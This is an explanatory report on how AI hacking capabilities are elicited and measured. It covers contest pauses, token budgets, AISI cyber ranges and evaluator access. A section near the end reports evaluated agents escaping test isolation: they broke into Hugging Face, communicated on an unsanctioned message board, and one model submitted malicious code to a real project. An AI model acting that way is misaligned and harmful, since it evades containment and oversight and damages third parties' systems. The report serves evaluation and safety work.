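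| Contest in 2025 | Length | CAI's running time | Best place | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 48 hours | 3 hours | 6th | 20th (21st in its makers' table) |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 72 hours | 3 hours | 22nd | 859th |
| Dragos | 48 hours | 24 hours | 1st | 6th |
| Pointer Overflow | 64 days | 24 hours, in blocks | 14th | 21st |
| Neurogrid | 78 hours | About 43 hours | 1st | 1st |

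CAI's makers say the pauses were planned and do not describe them as sandbagging. Nothing suggests that they wanted CAI to look weak, and they advertise its early ranks.

In AI vs. Humans, the pause probably made little difference to CAI's score, because CAI had already solved every challenge that any agent solved. In Cyber Apocalypse, it stopped with 69 hours left and more than half of the flags still to find. In two contests where it ran longer, CAI earned a large share of its points late: 39% of its Neurogrid points after the sixth hour, and 38% of its Dragos points after the seventh. If Cyber Apocalypse was similar, CAI only had to keep running past three hours to earn well over a third of its potential points. The published score is therefore a poor estimate of the most that CAI could do in that contest, even though nobody meant to mislead.

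The company concluded that CAI needed to run for longer to reach the top places, so before Neurogrid it improved CAI's ability to recover from errors and save its progress. This suggests that earlier versions were not well suited to running for days. Prize money may also have mattered, since CAI ran for three hours when the best AI team stood to win $750 and for about 43 hours when $50,000 was at stake.

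## What in-house evaluators now find on their own

CAI's makers switched it off after three hours in two contests, and professional evaluators have made a similar mistake. To keep tests affordable, they usually limit how many tokens an agent can use on each task. These limits did little harm while models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. However, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that newer models keep making progress. Working with Irregular, a company that has its own private hacking tests, AISI found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

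The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling over 4.6 doublings, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so an attacker could have cheaply obtained the successes that a smaller budget missed.

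The limits also distorted estimates of time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses a stricter version of this measure, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI says the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, so the higher estimate is partly an extrapolation. The higher limit also made the past year's progress look about 60% faster. Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first and hides the abilities that evaluators most want to know about.

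AISI and Irregular found this problem without a contest, but they have not found where the improvement stops. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks, and their performance did not level off as token budgets grew. AISI later gave Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens, and its performance was still rising at the limit. On a healthcare test, though, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, as it can by running an exploit.

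### How evaluators elicit

The AI Security Institute describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Its protocol makes the work more like an ordinary experiment. Researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They report both failures and successes in a common format so that colleagues don't repeat failed approaches.

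The institute also uses elicitation to model different attackers. A novice may not be able to write good prompts or recognise a useful answer, and few people can afford to run many copies of a model at once. Results from elaborate set-ups and contest winners' scores are therefore better evidence about well-funded groups than about lone novices.

Under METR's guidelines, if a run fails for a spurious reason, evaluators can fix the fault and continue, or count the run as a success. In DARPA's final, by contrast, a system that ran out of memory stopped scoring. METR also suggests a computing budget of at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. By that standard, even AISI's larger budgets are small. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. One of these networks, The Last Ones, would take an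 expert about 20 hours, so at $100 an hour METR's rule would call for at least $4,000.

In July 2026 a group of ten governments and government bodies published shared advice for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends dividing a test into three separate sets of tasks:

- two to five tasks for exploring how the model behaves
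- typically 70–80% of the tasks for improving the set-up
- the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

The last set serves the same purpose as the private test items in a Kaggle contest, except that evaluators must stop themselves from looking at it. They should also record every setting they tried and discarded. According to the advice, different models may need different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. A host-run tournament that gives every model the same prompt doesn't allow for this.

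The method is hard to apply to small tests. Cybench has 40 tasks, so only 8 to 12 would remain for the final score. With ten tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error would be 16 percentage points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more. It leaves tests of agents, which include most current hacking tests, to other guidance, although many of its recommendations apply to them.

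### The range that lasted one round

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks) that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder successor, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute worked on the new range for five months with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

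| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The widely quoted figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. The repeated runs are more valuable evidence, because a contest usually records only one attempt per agent. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would solve the range 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time, so the institute can say that the model succeeds reliably, not just that it can succeed.

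Success on Zero Energy is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than the designers intended. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The range had automatic defences but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond, and it was smaller than most company networks. The result is good evidence that the models can take over a network from inside, but much weaker evidence about whether they could break in from outside or avoid detection.

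Both Astra models solved the range every time, so it can't show how much more they could do. Thesis9 quotes the institute's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Outside entrants using the same models could have improved only on the time and cost. They might have made more difference with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored zero, possibly because of under-elicitation. The institute says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

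The Astra models also did some of the work that an entrant would once have done. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its ranges. A model that can build its own tools has less need for a clever scaffold, at least in hacking. But the set-up can still affect these models' scores, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

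Some private tests are still hard enough to measure improvement. On Irregular's FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any challenge at the highest level. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates for the others:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |

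Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are an imperfect guide to what AI finds difficult. Public tests are even less informative. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that the security company Armadin's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 its team considered those tests useless. Armadin sells AI-based attack testing, so it gains from that conclusion, but AISI's own suite of shorter tasks has also become too easy. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on its longest tasks, even with the 2.5-million-token limit.

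### Challenges that people with chatbots could not solve

RAND's results show that some tasks now need little elicitation. In an earlier study, RAND gave people eight hours to attempt hacking challenges with the best chatbots of August 2025. The participants included novices and technically skilled users, some with a background in security. They almost never solved the harder challenges, and the study found no statistically significant benefit from the chatbots.

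Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in less than an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people intervened only when a process got stuck.

Both the models and the way people used them changed between the studies, so the results can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Agents such as CAI could already do a good deal by August 2025, and anyone who took the earlier study as a measure of what AI could do then would probably have underestimated it. But RAND was measuring how much chatbots helped people, which is a different question.

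One model also used progress that another model had left on a target system. Sperisen and colleagues treat this mainly as a warning about half-repaired computers, but it also means at least one solution did not start from scratch. A contest that lets several agents attack the same machine could have the same problem.

An ordinary commercial agent solved every challenge, so a crowd of entrants could only have solved them faster. Outside ideas are most useful on tasks where a good in-house attempt still fails.

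### What developers' policies and the EU code require

Critical is the highest level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy. According to Thesis9, one criterion for this level is whether a model given only a high-level goal can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models at this level.

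Once a model has clearly passed a threshold, eliciting more capability would not change its level. Better elicitation matters more when a model seems to fall just short, because underestimating it could leave it without the safeguards it needs. If evaluators wanted outside entrants to check their work, the entrants would be most useful on borderline models.

Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Under the code, at least 20 business days counts as appropriate for most model evaluations. The code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, according to the International Network for Advanced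 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. External validity means that the results carry over to real conditions.

Outside evaluators have often had much less than 20 days. Charnock and colleagues report that those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. With so little time, evaluators can seldom build a scaffold for a particular model or rerun failed tests. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's system card on the 17th. AISI had already built the range, so it got a clear result despite the short test. The lack of time would have mattered more if the model had failed and staff had needed to find out why.

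### Who can use what

Charnock and colleagues propose a taxonomy that treats access to the model, information about it, and time to test it separately. They divide access to the model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning or answers from a version that doesn't refuse. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own examples. White-box access lets evaluators inspect all of the model's internal activity and retrain it more flexibly.

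Contest entrants usually get less access than any of these levels provides, because they use the public product after its release. But entrants who download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its internal parameters) have white-box access, which professional evaluators seldom get to a commercial model.

| Resource | Developer's staff | Outside evaluators | Contest entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
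| Unreleased models | Yes | Sometimes, often for a week or less | Rarely |
| Versions without refusals | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Retraining | Yes | Rarely for commercial models | Mostly for models they can download |
| Computing budget | Usually the largest | Enough at AISI for repeated long runs | Varies from a few dollars to DARPA's allowances |
| Time | Limited by the release date | Limited by the developer | Short during a live contest, otherwise unlimited |
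| Variety of ideas | One organisation's | One organisation's | Potentially many teams' |

The best open-weight models are somewhat weaker than the best commercial ones. AISI found that one of them, GLM-5.2, did about as well on AISI's shorter hacking tasks as the strongest models released four months earlier. The Decoder puts the gap between open and closed models at about seven months on The Last Ones. AISI says it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune them for the tests. Outsiders who retrained an open model might close part of the gap.

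For commercial models, the gap in access between insiders and outsiders has probably grown. In March 2025, CAI used a leading commercial model that was a few weeks old. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky security work and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. AISI tested the model with these safeguards off, which most contest entrants could not do.

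Money separates the two groups less than it might seem, because a hobbyist could afford $168 for one attempt at a range like Zero Energy. The Decoder reports that 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the median cost per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would have cost about $2,000 in total. The range took five months to build, and a contest organiser would have to do the same work.

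Outsiders' main remaining advantage is the variety of their ideas. Shared protocols save evaluators a lot of wasted effort, but they may lead different institutes to try the same things. Negative results can also go out of date. Evaluators had good reason to think larger token budgets were wasteful, until new models could use them. An outsider who had never seen the earlier results might have tried a larger budget sooner.

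### Keeping agents inside the test

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. During a separate evaluation by the AI Security Institute that month, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute reports that no harm resulted.

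Both organisations employ specialists in this work, and both failed to keep their agents inside the test. In an open contest, hundreds of entrants may run agents on their own computers, where the organiser can't check whether each agent is properly isolated. Giving entrants versions of the models that don't refuse requests would make their results more informative but any escape more dangerous.

Kaggle avoids much of this risk in its code competitions by running the entries itself, without an internet connection. AISI also disabled internet access for Zero Energy. But an offline contest excludes commercial models unless their developers cooperate, and the ARC Prize showed how much that can lower the best score.

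### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of in-house and outside elicitation that used the same model, the same dangerous-capability tasks and similar budgets. Palisade's contests came closest in purpose, but Palisade put little effort into its own entries, and the teams used different models.

A 2024 METR experiment separated a developer's contribution from an outside team's. Further rounds of training by OpenAI raised GPT-4's success rate on a mixed set of tasks from 5% to about 30%. METR's staff then improved the prompts and tools and had the agent choose among several possible actions. The rate rose to 38%, an increase that could be due to chance. The result suggests that outsiders add little once a developer has trained a model well to act as an agent, but it comes from one team and a very old model.

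The ARC-AGI-3 results from July 2026 suggest the opposite. An outside team's scaffold raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games far more than OpenAI's two changed settings had. However, OpenAI was making a point about the official test and may not have been trying for the highest score.
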